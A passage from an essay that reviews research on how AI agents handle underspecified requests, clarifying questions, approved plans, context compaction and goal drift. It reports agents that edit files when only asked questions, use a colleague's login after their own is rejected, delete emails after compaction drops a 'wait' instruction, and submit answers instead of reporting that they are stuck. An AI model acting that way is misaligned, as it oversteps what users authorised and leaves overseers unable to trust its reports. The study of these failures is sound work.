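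In the second scenario, the simulated user asks only "how" and "why" questions and never requests a change. Kimi K3 edited files anyway in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When one user asked how feasible something was, DeepSeek replied that it was fully feasible and that it had already implemented it. The count includes minor edits, such as changes to comments and documentation. Still, a user reviewing a clean-up plan might ask "Could we delete the mail server's logs too?" and want only an answer. A planning mode that blocks edits protects the user if the agent takes the question as an order.

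In the third scenario, the system rejects the agent's own login, but a colleague's login is available. The models used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. This may understate the risk, since in some sessions the agent never found the second login. A user who approves a plan to publish code has agreed to the goal, but has no right to let the agent use someone else's login.

### What the developers ask of their models

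OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes, the model should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". This guidance is close to the value-of-information rule.

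An earlier edition of OpenAI's Model Spec included the rule "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", which the blogger thezvi lists as a guideline in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Guidelines have the lowest authority in OpenAI's system, and hints from the context can override them. If a user is obviously in a hurry, the model might therefore state an assumption instead of asking a question, even if the user hasn't told it to.

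According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model doing agentic work should fill in details on its own rather than ask about every gap, while controlling its effects on the outside world. It should avoid irreversible actions and unpleasant surprises, keep its actions in proportion to the goal and prefer steps it can undo, but weigh all of this against finishing quickly and well.

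OpenAI compares an agent's agreed limits to a contract that defines the scope of a consultant's work. Since September 2025, its Model Spec has authorised an agent to act only with the user's explicit or implicit agreement on permitted actions, subgoals and costs. The release notes list no change to this rule up to the August 2026 edition. Implicit agreement leaves plenty of room for dispute. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder has presumably agreed to some deletions, but it's unclear whether they have agreed to losing an old password file.

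In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI also ranks instructions by source, placing its own rules above those of developers and users, and gives the model's own messages no authority. A plan that the agent drafts therefore becomes binding only when the user adopts it, and a later instruction from the user overrides it.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, puts more emphasis on how much time an agent can waste by waiting for a person during a long autonomous task. Anthropic wants Claude to find a way to ask someone its question, or to make its choices clear and reversible, and to keep working in the meantime. It considers a pause most worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

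Anthropic's constitution treats limits of authority as a matter of professional conduct rather than a contract. Claude should stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do. When it meets an obstacle such as a denied permission, Anthropic wants it to be wary of reasoning its way to the conclusion that a safeguard doesn't apply. It is better for Claude to report that it can't do the task than to get around the safeguard. The locked-file scenario presents this situation, although Lim and Neo did not test any Claude models.

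Both companies put the most emphasis on actions that are hard to undo, but UnderspecBench suggests that agents have been least sensitive to reversibility. The documents describe intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully match the Model Spec.

### Filling in the details or contesting the goal

Both companies also leave room for an agent to disagree. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says a model should give users critical feedback when appropriate. Anthropic wants Claude to point out when a course of action seems mistaken and then respect the decision of the person in charge. An agent following either company's guidance could argue against deleting the logs, but would not secretly keep them if the user insisted.

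There is much less evidence about how often agents object to a request. Disagreement with the goal was not among the five most common reasons Anthropic found for Claude Code stopping work. In UnderspecBench, agents explicitly refused in at most 2.5% of runs. Neither finding is strong evidence about agents' willingness to object, because most of these requests probably gave them no good reason to. Every task in UnderspecBench has a correct action, so an agent that argued for leaving a branch alone would count as not having acted.

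A better test would include a reason to object that the agent could find for itself. For example, the log folder might contain a letter from the auditors asking the company to keep everything. The experimenter could then see whether the agent mentions the letter before it proposes a plan, quietly plans to archive the files, or deletes them as instructed. Quietly archiving the files would save the records, but the agent would have replaced the user's goal without telling the user. If it wrote "You asked me to delete these logs, but the auditors want them, so I suggest archiving them", the user could decide whether to keep the logs.

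## How agreed terms are lost during long work

An approved plan is usually only text in the agent's context, so its terms can get lost during a long task. Suppose the user and the agent have agreed to archive log files more than twelve months old and to leave the mail server alone. If the term about the mail server drops out of the context, the agent can archive that server's logs too while otherwise doing the work competently. Terms can drop out when the harness shortens a long conversation to make room. A model can also neglect terms that are still in the context, either because the user gave them in scattered messages or because hours of later text conflict with them.

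### Terms that arrive in pieces

An agent that asks questions receives its task in parts, and models often handle this badly. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into fragments. A simulated user started with the general request, then revealed at most one more fragment per message. In one arithmetic problem, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages give the number of snowballs he needs, how many he makes in an hour and how fast they melt.

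The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each instruction. They report average performance of 90% when models received the whole instruction at once and 65% when they received it in pieces. The paper's detailed results suggest a larger loss, from about 84% to about 49% on average, on the four kinds of task with a right or wrong answer. Rewording the instructions explains little of the loss, because models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95% of their original performance.

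The models' consistency declined more than their ability. When the same instruction arrived in pieces, a model's good and bad runs were about 50 points apart. Laban and colleagues attribute much of the problem to models answering too early. A model guesses the missing details, writes a full solution, and keeps building on it after the user has supplied facts that contradict it. The two reasoning models tested did no better than the others.

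Clarifying questions may cause some of the same loss of reliability, since the answers also arrive over several messages. Two models became much less reliable when the researchers split instructions into just two parts. But models in the test had no sign that more information was coming, so they often answered too soon. An agent that asks a question has already found a gap and can wait for the answer before it commits to a solution.

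Training results support this explanation. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to wait for the last message before answering, and then to respond as it would to a single complete request. The model's accuracy on instructions given in pieces rose from 44.7% to 71.7%.

An agent with an incomplete request can only ask or guess. In the SWE-Clar tests, asking was clearly worthwhile, but agents still did worse than with complete requirements, perhaps partly because they received the answers in pieces.

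Newer models still lose a lot of accuracy. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, repeated the comparison on 414 tasks with eight models. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% with a single message to 55.4% over several. The average includes two small, older models, but recent ones also did much worse on everything except programming:

| Task | Claude Sonnet 5, one message | Claude Sonnet 5, several | GPT-5.6 Luna, one message | GPT-5.6 Luna, several |
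|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 97% | 88% | 96% | 93% |
| Arithmetic problems | 95% | 65% | 95% | 77% |
| Using software tools | 95% | 51% | 87% | 41% |
| Database queries | 94% | 42% | 94% | 43% |

Further discussion lowered accuracy again, even when it left the requirements unchanged. Two extra messages clarifying an existing requirement lowered accuracy by another 4.4 points on average. When the simulated user proposed a change and then rejected it, accuracy was 8.1 points lower than in the ordinary piecemeal conversation. For example, a buyer who needs four bags might suggest two and then decide to stay with four. The models' new errors often contained the rejected value.

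This could be a problem for agents that offer options. If the agent suggests a 90-day cutoff and the user chooses twelve months, both numbers stay in the context. In the experiment, however, the user made both the proposal and the decision, so the results don't show how well models keep track of options they offered themselves.

### What compaction removes

A model can only process a limited amount of text at once, and a long task can exceed that limit. Most harnesses deal with this through compaction, which replaces the long context with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. It usually works like this:

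1. After each step, the harness compares the length of the context with a threshold.
2. When the context reaches the threshold, the harness tells a model, usually the one doing the work, to summarise the work so far.
3. The harness starts a fresh context with its standing instructions, the summary and a prompt to continue.
4. The agent works from the summary. When the context fills up again, the harness has the model summarise that summary along with everything that has happened since.

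Harnesses usually compact the context when it reaches 90–95% of its maximum length, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). Some compact much earlier because models perform worse as their context grows, an effect that *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls context rot. Others compact at fixed intervals. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that this can interrupt a subtask and erase information the agent still needs.

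For the log files, a summary might say "Archiving logs older than twelve months. Web server finished. Next: remaining servers." This describes the agent's progress fairly but omits that the agent must not touch one of the machines, so the next step now includes that machine. A limit missing from one summary will also be missing from later ones unless somebody restates it or the agent finds it in a file.

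Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, described a failure of this kind in February 2026. She had told her agent, which ran on the open-source assistant OpenClaw, to confirm with her before acting on her email. It began deleting messages anyway, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. She said compaction had removed her instruction.

The incident led Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, to test a similar situation under controlled conditions. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails to delete but not to act until they told it to. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, they compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which gave no permission to delete anything.

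In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails before compaction, but it deleted some afterwards in 30. The summary dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (about 37%). The agent also deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept the instruction. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found a similar pattern in seven models, which never broke a rule while it was in their full context but broke it in 30% of runs after compaction.

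Wang and colleagues call a user instruction like "Don't act until I tell you to" a side constraint. It specifies how to carry out a task and stays in force for later steps. Removing it leaves the goal intact, so the agent can carry on without any sign that something is missing. The researchers inserted side constraints into long chats, tool-using sessions and research sessions, then had a model judge whether each summary of a session still contained them. On average, the summaries kept only 17% of the constraints.

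That average exaggerates the problem somewhat because it includes crude methods, such as keeping only the last five turns, which lost nearly everything. The researchers also created the long chats artificially by joining about 128 separate conversations into each one, so there was little reason for a summariser to treat an instruction from the first conversation as still relevant.

The results for real coding sessions are more convincing. Wang and colleagues took 126 side constraints that people had written in GitHub issues and compacted the sessions in which agents worked on those issues. No compaction method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. However, most of the summarisers were fairly small open models. In the tests with inserted constraints, GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98% of them, depending on the material.

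Users can slightly improve the odds that a summary keeps a constraint through how they word it. This table shows how often summaries by gpt-oss-120b kept a constraint from the start of a tool-using session. Each of the two columns covers a different summarising prompt. The researchers chose Pi's prompt to match the Yue incident.

| Wording of the constraint | Anthropic's prompt | Pi's prompt |
|---|---|---|
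| Plain | 9.1% | 24.4% |
| With "For the rest of this session" | 18.5% | 36.3% |
| With "This is an important constraint" | 22.0% | 38.3% |
| With both | 24.1% | 37.1% |

Most of the methods also kept a constraint more often when it came late in the conversation, probably because it was closer to the request for a summary. Repeating the constraint helped too, although the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions. Agents in the coding sessions sometimes restated a constraint as they worked, which may be one reason those sessions did better than most of the artificial ones. Shorter contexts helped more than any wording. In the tool-using sessions, summaries kept about 90% of constraints when the context was only 10,000 tokens long. But a harness that compacts that early has to compact far more often, and it can lose constraints each time.

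Salle and colleagues found the same weakness in stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one of their tests, an agent had to rebuild an existing program without copying the original, using the internet or submitting work derived from the original. On average, about one of these three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The test used only two programs, and results varied a lot between models. Agents also didn't necessarily break the rules that went missing.

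In their analysis of real user sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to touch about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Yet starting compaction earlier or later made no measurable difference to task scores for the two models with the largest context windows. Salle and colleagues explain that the agent's files remain on disk, so it can reread its own work and reconstruct most of what a summary omits. It can't recover a rule this way if the user gave it only in conversation. An agent can therefore score well on a benchmark that checks only the finished program, even while it is losing the user's rules.

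Compaction may damage the work itself in other settings. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) took runs in which agents had succeeded, compacted their contexts partway through and tested whether a model could still finish the task. Claude Opus 5 did best, at 68.5%, compared with an average of 56.7%. Compaction probably doesn't account for every failure, since some of those runs might have failed on a second attempt without it.

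### Terms that are present but outweighed

An agent can also depart from an instruction that stays in its context. Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its original goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied it by having agents manage a fictional firm's investments. The agents' standing instructions were either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agents also received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal, though none directly told them to change.

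The drift score measures how much the share of the available budget that an agent invested in line with its goal fell under this pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. Four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when their goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. The drift nearly disappeared with stronger wording that called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told the agent to ignore the other one completely.

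Strong wording helped much less when agents had to switch goals. In another version, the agent had to pursue profits temporarily, notice when the fund reached a set size, and then return to reducing emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong stocks after the switch, even when the first phase had lasted more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Agents were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

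Arike and colleagues looked for the cause by replacing the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead filled it with examples of the agent giving nonsensical replies, drift increased with the number of examples. This suggests that the agents drifted more because they were repeating the pattern of their earlier behaviour than because they were far from the original instruction. The researchers call the evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

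An agent cleaning up servers could fall into a similar pattern. After three hours, its context may contain hundreds of examples of archiving old files and one sentence that exempts the mail server.

Later models resist direct pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the profit version of the experiment with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted over 30 quarters, but the older GPT-4o-mini did.

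The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, and had them continue it for ten quarters. They used a score that reflects the portfolio at each moment:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in line with the goal − money against it) / total budget

An agent's score is the share of its budget in the wrong stocks, so an agent with 20% in the wrong stocks scores 0.2. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued GPT-4o-mini's drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but often failed to act on it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal.

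Models had even more trouble when they inherited a run with a change of goal. After GPT-4o-mini had spent 32 quarters on the temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the portfolio within ten quarters. Most of the other models put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones.

Some of this apparent drift came from an underspecified request. When Menon and colleagues stated explicitly that the agent had to use the entire budget, including the stocks it already held, GPT-5-mini went from incomplete to consistent recovery, though the other models changed little. A clarifying question at the start might have prevented this kind of drift.

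The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged them to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered well from an inherited record, with Qwen3-235B the main exception. Sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, and the models may also have had prior preferences about who should be treated first.

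Both studies used artificial conflicts between two goals, and the models they tested are no longer the newest. The results are still a reason for caution when one agent hands over to another. If a cheaper model does the first half of a clean-up and begins to archive files from the mail server, a stronger model that receives the full record may continue archiving them, even though it would have respected the limit if it had started the job itself.

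### Keeping the terms in force

The easiest remedy is to restate the agreement. Laban and colleagues tried two ways of doing this with GPT-4o, which averaged 93.0% when it received complete instructions and 59.1% when it received them in pieces. Repeating all the earlier pieces in every message raised the lower average to 65.3%, while repeating them once, in a final message, raised it to 76.6%. They consider the second method unrealistic because nobody knows in advance which message of an ordinary conversation will be the last. However, an agent with a planning stage can restate the complete agreement just before it starts work.

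Starting a new conversation may work even better. GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it received all the fragments in the first message, so Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have said, then take the result to a new conversation. The user should check that result, since it is also a model-written summary and can omit the same kinds of limits.

Restating a term doesn't always make the agent follow it. In the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues used the first message after compaction to repeat the instruction to wait. The agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30. In their published example, the summary had already changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, so the repeated instruction conflicted with the summary. Automatic plan reminders would save the user from having to repeat terms, but they could conflict with a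 faulty summary in the same way.

Another option is to store the terms where compaction can't rewrite them. Wang and colleagues did this with a register. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message and adds any side constraints to the register, which the harness attaches to the summary after each compaction. The register kept 90% to 95% of the constraints, compared with 1% to 12% for the summaries alone.

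With the register attached, models chose the answer that respected the constraint in 93% to 96% of test questions, up from about 54%. Each question had two possible answers, so 54% is close to chance. The check takes at most 13 seconds for a context of 100,000 tokens.

The register may be less reliable for terms that the user and agent worked out together, because it draws only on the user's messages. If the agent asks "Should I leave the mail server alone?" and the user replies "Yes", the user's message doesn't contain the limit. The paper also describes how to add constraints but not how to remove one that the user later withdraws. A harness could avoid both problems by storing the approved plan and updating it whenever the user agrees to a change.

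The agent also has to see the stored terms at the right time. Salle and colleagues saved the entire conversation to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. This did not improve task scores, and on one benchmark GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They measured the quality of the work rather than obedience to rules, but the result suggests that an archive cannot replace a short list placed directly in the context. Storage also does not keep terms from being outweighed, since the agents in the stock-trading experiments had their goal in context the whole time.

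Software can enforce some terms without relying on the model. If the agent's account has no access to the mail server, the agent can't change the server even if a summary omits the exemption. In the inbox experiment, a delete function that stayed locked until the user pressed a button would have prevented the deletions in all 30 sessions. This works for limits a program can check, such as which machines or folders the agent may use, how much it may spend, and which actions need approval. It can't enforce "keep anything the auditors might need", because someone has to judge which files that covers.

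For terms that call for judgment, the agent can ask again. But it has no reason to ask about a limit it no longer knows about. The task would seem clear, so under the value-of-information rule the agent would calculate that a question has no value. The harness therefore has to trigger the question, and compaction is an obvious time to do it.

Asking after every compaction could tire the user. At the lowest threshold that Salle and colleagues tested, the GPT models compacted their contexts 15 to 28 times per run on average, and a user who gets that many requests will probably stop reading them. The harness could instead have the agent ask only before its first irreversible action after a compaction. The agent would show the user its current list of limits and the files it is about to delete, so the user could notice that the mail server is due to be deleted but missing from the limits.

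## Whether an agreed task is pursued more durably than an assigned one

Stored terms and locked functions protect a limit whether the agent helped to set it or was given it. Participation would add some protection if helping to set a task made agents stick to it longer. Testing this requires an exact measure of persistence, because an agent can either abandon the task or its limits too early or continue after it should have stopped.

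A task is in force until the agent finishes it, finds that it is impossible, or learns that the user has withdrawn it. Durability is the share of runs that keep to the task during that time:

D(t) = (runs in force at step t that have kept every term so far) / (all runs in force at step t)

An agent that stops work for no good reason counts as breaking a term. If the task is still in force in 200 runs at step 100, and the agent has kept every term in 150 of them, D(100) is 0.75. Agreed tasks are more durable than assigned ones if D is higher for them at the same step and under the same pressure. Carrying on too long needs a separate measure, such as the number of actions the agent takes after the user cancels the task.

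### When an agent may drop a goal

Logicians had a precise account of holding on to a goal long before language-model agents existed. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, specify how committed an agent is to a goal by stating when it can drop it. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, use a slightly different version of the definition. In their version, an agent has a persistent goal p, held for a reason q, if three things are true:

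- The agent believes that p is not true yet.
- It wants p to become true at some point.
- It goes on wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p can never become true, or that q is false.

The reason is optional. Without one, the agent is "fanatically" committed and gives up the goal only when it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. Rao and Georgeff, in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call a commitment with a reason a relativized commitment.

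For the log files, p could be "every web server log older than twelve months is in the archive", and q could be "the user wants this". An agent with this persistent goal keeps archiving when the work gets tedious or a colleague emails to suggest something more interesting. It stops when it believes all the old logs are in the archive, the archive can't take them, or the user has changed their mind.

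The third condition covers all of the agent's future behavior. If compaction removes the goal from the context and the agent then stops pursuing it, the agent never had a persistent goal in this sense, even if it had pursued the goal steadily until then. An observer therefore can't confirm a persistent goal from the agent's first few steps or its promise to finish the job.

The definition also suits goals better than limits. A limit such as "The agent has never touched the mail server" is true at the start and has to stay true. If it is part of p, one violation makes p impossible, and the agent may then drop the whole goal, even though the user would surely still want it to leave the rest of the mail server alone. An experimenter should therefore record every violation, since D counts only the first.

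### Goals that two parties share

Levesque and colleagues use the example of a convoy to extend the definition to two parties. Driver A leads and driver B follows until B knows the way home. If each driver merely intends to do his own part, A can drop the goal and speed away when he realises that he doesn't know where B lives, leaving B puzzled. Even if both drivers are considerate, when B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on.

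The remedy depends on mutual belief, which means that both parties believe something, each believes that the other believes it, and so on. A joint persistent goal lasts until the parties mutually believe that p is true, that p is impossible, or that the reason for it has gone. Until then, each party must be in one of three states:

- It still wants p.
- It believes that p is true and wants to make this mutually believed.
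- It believes that p is impossible and wants to make this mutually believed.

If one party to a joint goal privately discovers that the goal is finished or hopeless, it can stop working on it but has to tell the other party. Suppose the archive rejects the log files because it is full. An agent with a joint goal would have to report the problem, whereas an agent with only a private goal could end the session, and the user might assume the files were safe. In many of its HIL-BENCH failures, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer instead of reporting the problem.

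This logic gives little reason to expect an agent to pursue an agreed task longer than an assigned one. Levesque and colleagues prove that each party to a joint goal also holds it as an individual persistent goal, which it drops for the usual reasons. The agreement mainly adds a duty to communicate.

A joint goal lasts longer than an individual one when one party privately learns that the reason for the goal has gone. An agent with an individual goal can drop it as soon as it believes this. The joint definition has no state for a party that has learned this privately, so that party must keep the goal until both know. For example, if the agent finds a letter in which the auditors tell the user to leave every log in place, it can't just cancel the job. But it can stop moving files while it shows the user the letter, because the definition only requires it to want p "at some point".

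Under the definition, an agent also keeps the goal when the other party is silent. If the user hasn't replied for three hours, the agent may suspect that they have lost interest, but it relies on them to say so. Levesque and colleagues argue that this is rational because a team in which everyone quits at the first doubt would fall apart. Their argument assumes that the parties can always reach a correct mutual belief eventually. A user who has gone home for the night may not read a message until the work is finished, so an agent should be more reluctant to continue without a reply when its next action is irreversible.

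### Dropping a task the user no longer wants

An hour into the job, the user writes, "Stop, leave the logs where they are." An agent with a fanatical commitment would keep archiving, because the message doesn't show that the files are already archived or that archiving them is impossible. This would fully meet the definition of persistence but wouldn't help the user. An assistant does a task because someone wants it done, so its commitment needs a reason clause that refers to that wish.

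The choice of reason, q, affects when the agent stops. If q is "the disk is nearly full", the agent could carry on after the user's message because the disk is still nearly full. It could also quit when somebody else frees up space, even though the user still wants the old logs archived. The user's purpose can help the agent interpret the task, but the user should still decide whether the agent continues.

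A joint goal is also too symmetrical for the relationship between a user and an agent. By definition, neither party can end the commitment until both know why, but a user should be able to end a task without convincing the agent. *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2019) describes a social commitment that fits better, in which a debtor promises a creditor to bring something about. The creditor can release the debtor at any time while the commitment is active. The debtor can also cancel, but cancelling counts as a violation once any condition attached to the promise has been met. If the agent is the debtor and the user is the creditor, the user can call off the archiving with one message, but the agent breaks its promise if it abandons the job.

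Telang and colleagues distinguish this public commitment from the agent's private goal, which goes through its own stages. Releasing the agent from its promise doesn't automatically remove the goal, so they propose rules an agent can follow to keep the two consistent. A language-model agent has a similar problem when the user's "stop" is one line in a context alongside an approved plan and hundreds of archiving commands. A good test of durability therefore has to check that the agent stops when the user withdraws the task.

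### Following a plan that someone else wrote

Three studies are relevant to whether agents keep to agreed tasks longer than assigned ones, but none tests a model on the same specification both as an order and as the outcome of a dialogue.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examines plans that the experimenters supplied. It analyses 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a harness for fixing software bugs, with four models. SWE-agent's standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code and validate the patch. The study compares this plan with seven alternatives, including giving no plan, omitting a phase, adding one, changing the order and repeating the plan every five steps.

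They scored each run with

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that appear in the run. Order is the share that first appear in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds kinds of work outside the plan. For example, an agent that finds the code, patches it and submits the result has skipped two of the four planned phases. It scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, which gives a compliance of 0.63.

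Devstral-small went through the phases of the standard plan in order but often added work of its own, while GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction test on easier bugs. Much of this behaviour came from training, since both models still followed much of the plan when Liu and colleagues removed it from the instructions.

Agents could also follow habit instead of an explicit instruction. When one version of the plan told agents to patch the code before writing the reproduction test, Devstral-small usually wrote the test first anyway. Its average order score on the bugs it fixed was 0.75, exactly what an agent would get by sticking to the original sequence.

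Any comparison of agreed and assigned plans is difficult because an agent that helps write a plan will probably propose the steps it takes by habit. It may then follow the plan closely because it would have taken those steps anyway. Goal-setting experiments with people faced a similar problem when participants chose easier or harder goals than a manager would have set.

The reminders provide better evidence about persistence. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, and the improvement remained when Liu and colleagues looked only at tasks with consistent results under the standard plan. Repetition can therefore help an agent that had no part in writing the plan. It's less clear that the reminders worked by making agents follow the plan, because compliance improved for DeepSeek-V3 but stayed about the same for the other three.

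Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than no plan. GPT-5 mini, for example, did much worse when the plan left out validation. The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because DeepSeek-R1 produced malformed tool commands in 349 tasks when the plan omitted the reproduction test. Still, an agent that sticks to a bad plan doesn't help the user, even if they agreed on it together.

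Closer compliance was also not always associated with success. For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, compliance was significantly higher in runs that fixed the bug. The difference was not significant for DeepSeek-V3. For GPT-5 mini, compliance was slightly lower in successful runs, perhaps because that model followed the plan more closely on hard bugs.

The compliance score has a serious gap as a measure of durability because it depends only on which kinds of work appear and when each first appears. An agent that goes through the four phases in its first ten steps and then spends fifty steps repeating them at random gets a perfect score. The study is therefore much better evidence of whether agents take up a plan than of how long they keep to it.

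### Following a plan the agent wrote itself

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested with three models whether writing a plan is enough to make an agent follow it reliably. Each agent first chose a type of plan, such as a fixed list of steps or a set of subgoals, and wrote one for its task. It then worked in an ordinary loop, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. The plan stayed available as text, but nothing forced the agent to follow it.

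A program then checked whether the agent had followed the declared order in carrying out all the steps the program could score. The agent could take extra actions between steps. The table shows the share of runs that passed. ALFWorld consists of simulated household tasks, while Mind2Web and WebArena test agents on websites.

| Model | ALFWorld | Mind2Web | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
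| DeepSeek-V4 | 27.4% | 44.6% | 25.4% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 23.7% | 36.1% | 23.5% | 42.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 21.5% | 28.2% | 12.1% | 61.4% |

The paper's headline range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks leaves out Gemma's 12.1%, and the range in its text for WebArena, 65.6–69.1%, doesn't match the table. By any of these figures, agents often departed from plans they had just written.

On ALFWorld, agents kept to 36–50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5–21% of those with six or seven. Some decline is expected because a longer plan offers more chances to miss a step. If every step had the same independent chance of success, DeepSeek-V4's rate of 37% on the shorter plans would imply about 23% on the longer ones, close to the 21% it achieved. By the same calculation, Gemma's rate would have fallen from 50% to about 36%, but it fell to 5%. Gemma may have lost track of longer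 plans, or its longer plans may have covered harder tasks.

The check is also not very reliable. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs, and Oota and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The program's kappa with the two people was 0.31 and 0.34, and the people's kappa with each other was only 0.35. It is apparently hard to judge whether an agent has "followed" a loosely worded plan. A limit such as "don't touch the mail server" would be a clearer test.

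Writing a plan did little to improve success rates. Agents that declared a plan did better than agents that didn't in six of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, and worse in the other six. Success rates improved more when software made the agent work through the plan's structure. With DeepSeek-V4 on ALFWorld, success rose from 48% to 72% when the software enforced the type of plan the agent had chosen.

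Success reached 92% when the researchers imposed one type of plan on every task. In that type, the agent tries several plans and a judge picks the best result, so some of the gain comes from extra attempts. The researchers also used the test results to identify the best type, which the agent couldn't do. Even so, the agent's own choice did worse than the best imposed type in eleven of the twelve combinations.

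These results count against the idea that authorship alone makes an agent reliable. They leave open whether authorship has some effect, because no agent received a comparable plan from someone else. An experimenter could easily add that comparison by giving each declared plan to a fresh copy of the agent as an order. If the copy kept to 15% of the plans and the original to 25%, authorship would matter even though both rates are low.

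### GPT-4o and the essay it chose to write

The third study varied choice directly, although it measured opinions rather than work on a task. In experiments, people who write an essay against their own view often move toward its position, particularly if they believe they chose to write it. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) tested GPT-4o in the same way.

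GPT-4o wrote a positive or negative essay about Vladimir Putin, or a control essay on an unrelated subject. It then rated Putin on four questions, with instructions to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge. In the first experiment, which had 150 runs, its ratings shifted greatly toward whichever view it had expressed in the essay.

The second experiment had 900 runs. In half of them, the researchers told GPT-4o that it could freely choose which essay to write, but that one kind would be more useful to them. In the other half, they demanded one kind. The table shows the average rating of Putin, where 0 is the average over all runs and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

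| Essay | No choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Control | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Negative | −0.913 | −1.081 |

Choice significantly raised ratings after positive essays (d = 0.98) and significantly lowered them after negative essays (d = 0.25). Control ratings were also slightly higher with choice, so the two effects are closer in size when measured from the matching control group. By that measure, choice added 0.29 to the shift after a positive essay and 0.27 after a negative one.

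After a positive essay, GPT-4o's shift was 0.95 when the researchers demanded the essay and 1.24 when they offered a choice, so about three quarters of the shift occurred without any choice. Lehr and colleagues note that people usually change their views much less when they have no choice. They suggest that much of GPT-4o's shift may be a context-window effect, in which praise earlier in the text makes later praise more likely.

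They argue that such an effect can't explain the influence of choice, which they interpret as an analogue of the human drive for consistency. The effect of choice also remained after they accounted for Claude 3.5's ratings of the essays' quality and positivity, so GPT-4o probably wasn't just persuaded by better essays.

The remaining, simpler explanation is that the offer of a choice is also text in the context, and a model trained on human writing could respond to it without any sense of self. People who choose to write in praise of a politician are more likely to admire him than people ordered to do so. A model that predicts how such a writer would continue should therefore give a higher rating after a free choice. The two prompts also differed in tone, since one was an explanation of what would be useful and the other was a demand. Miriam Erez's and Gary Latham's scripts for assigning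 goals to people differed in much the same way.

The second experiment repeated the basic result of the first, but with the same model, topic and research team. Tests with other models and less familiar subjects would show how general the result is. More importantly for durability, GPT-4o answered the questions right after writing the essay. The experiment had no long task, no competing instruction and no penalty for changing course. The result shows that a model can respond to whether the text describes an action as chosen, which is a reason to test for a similar effect with agreed and assigned tasks.

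### Three explanations for greater persistence

If an experiment found that agents kept to agreed tasks longer than assigned ones, the dialogue could have helped in three ways, only one of which resembles commitment.

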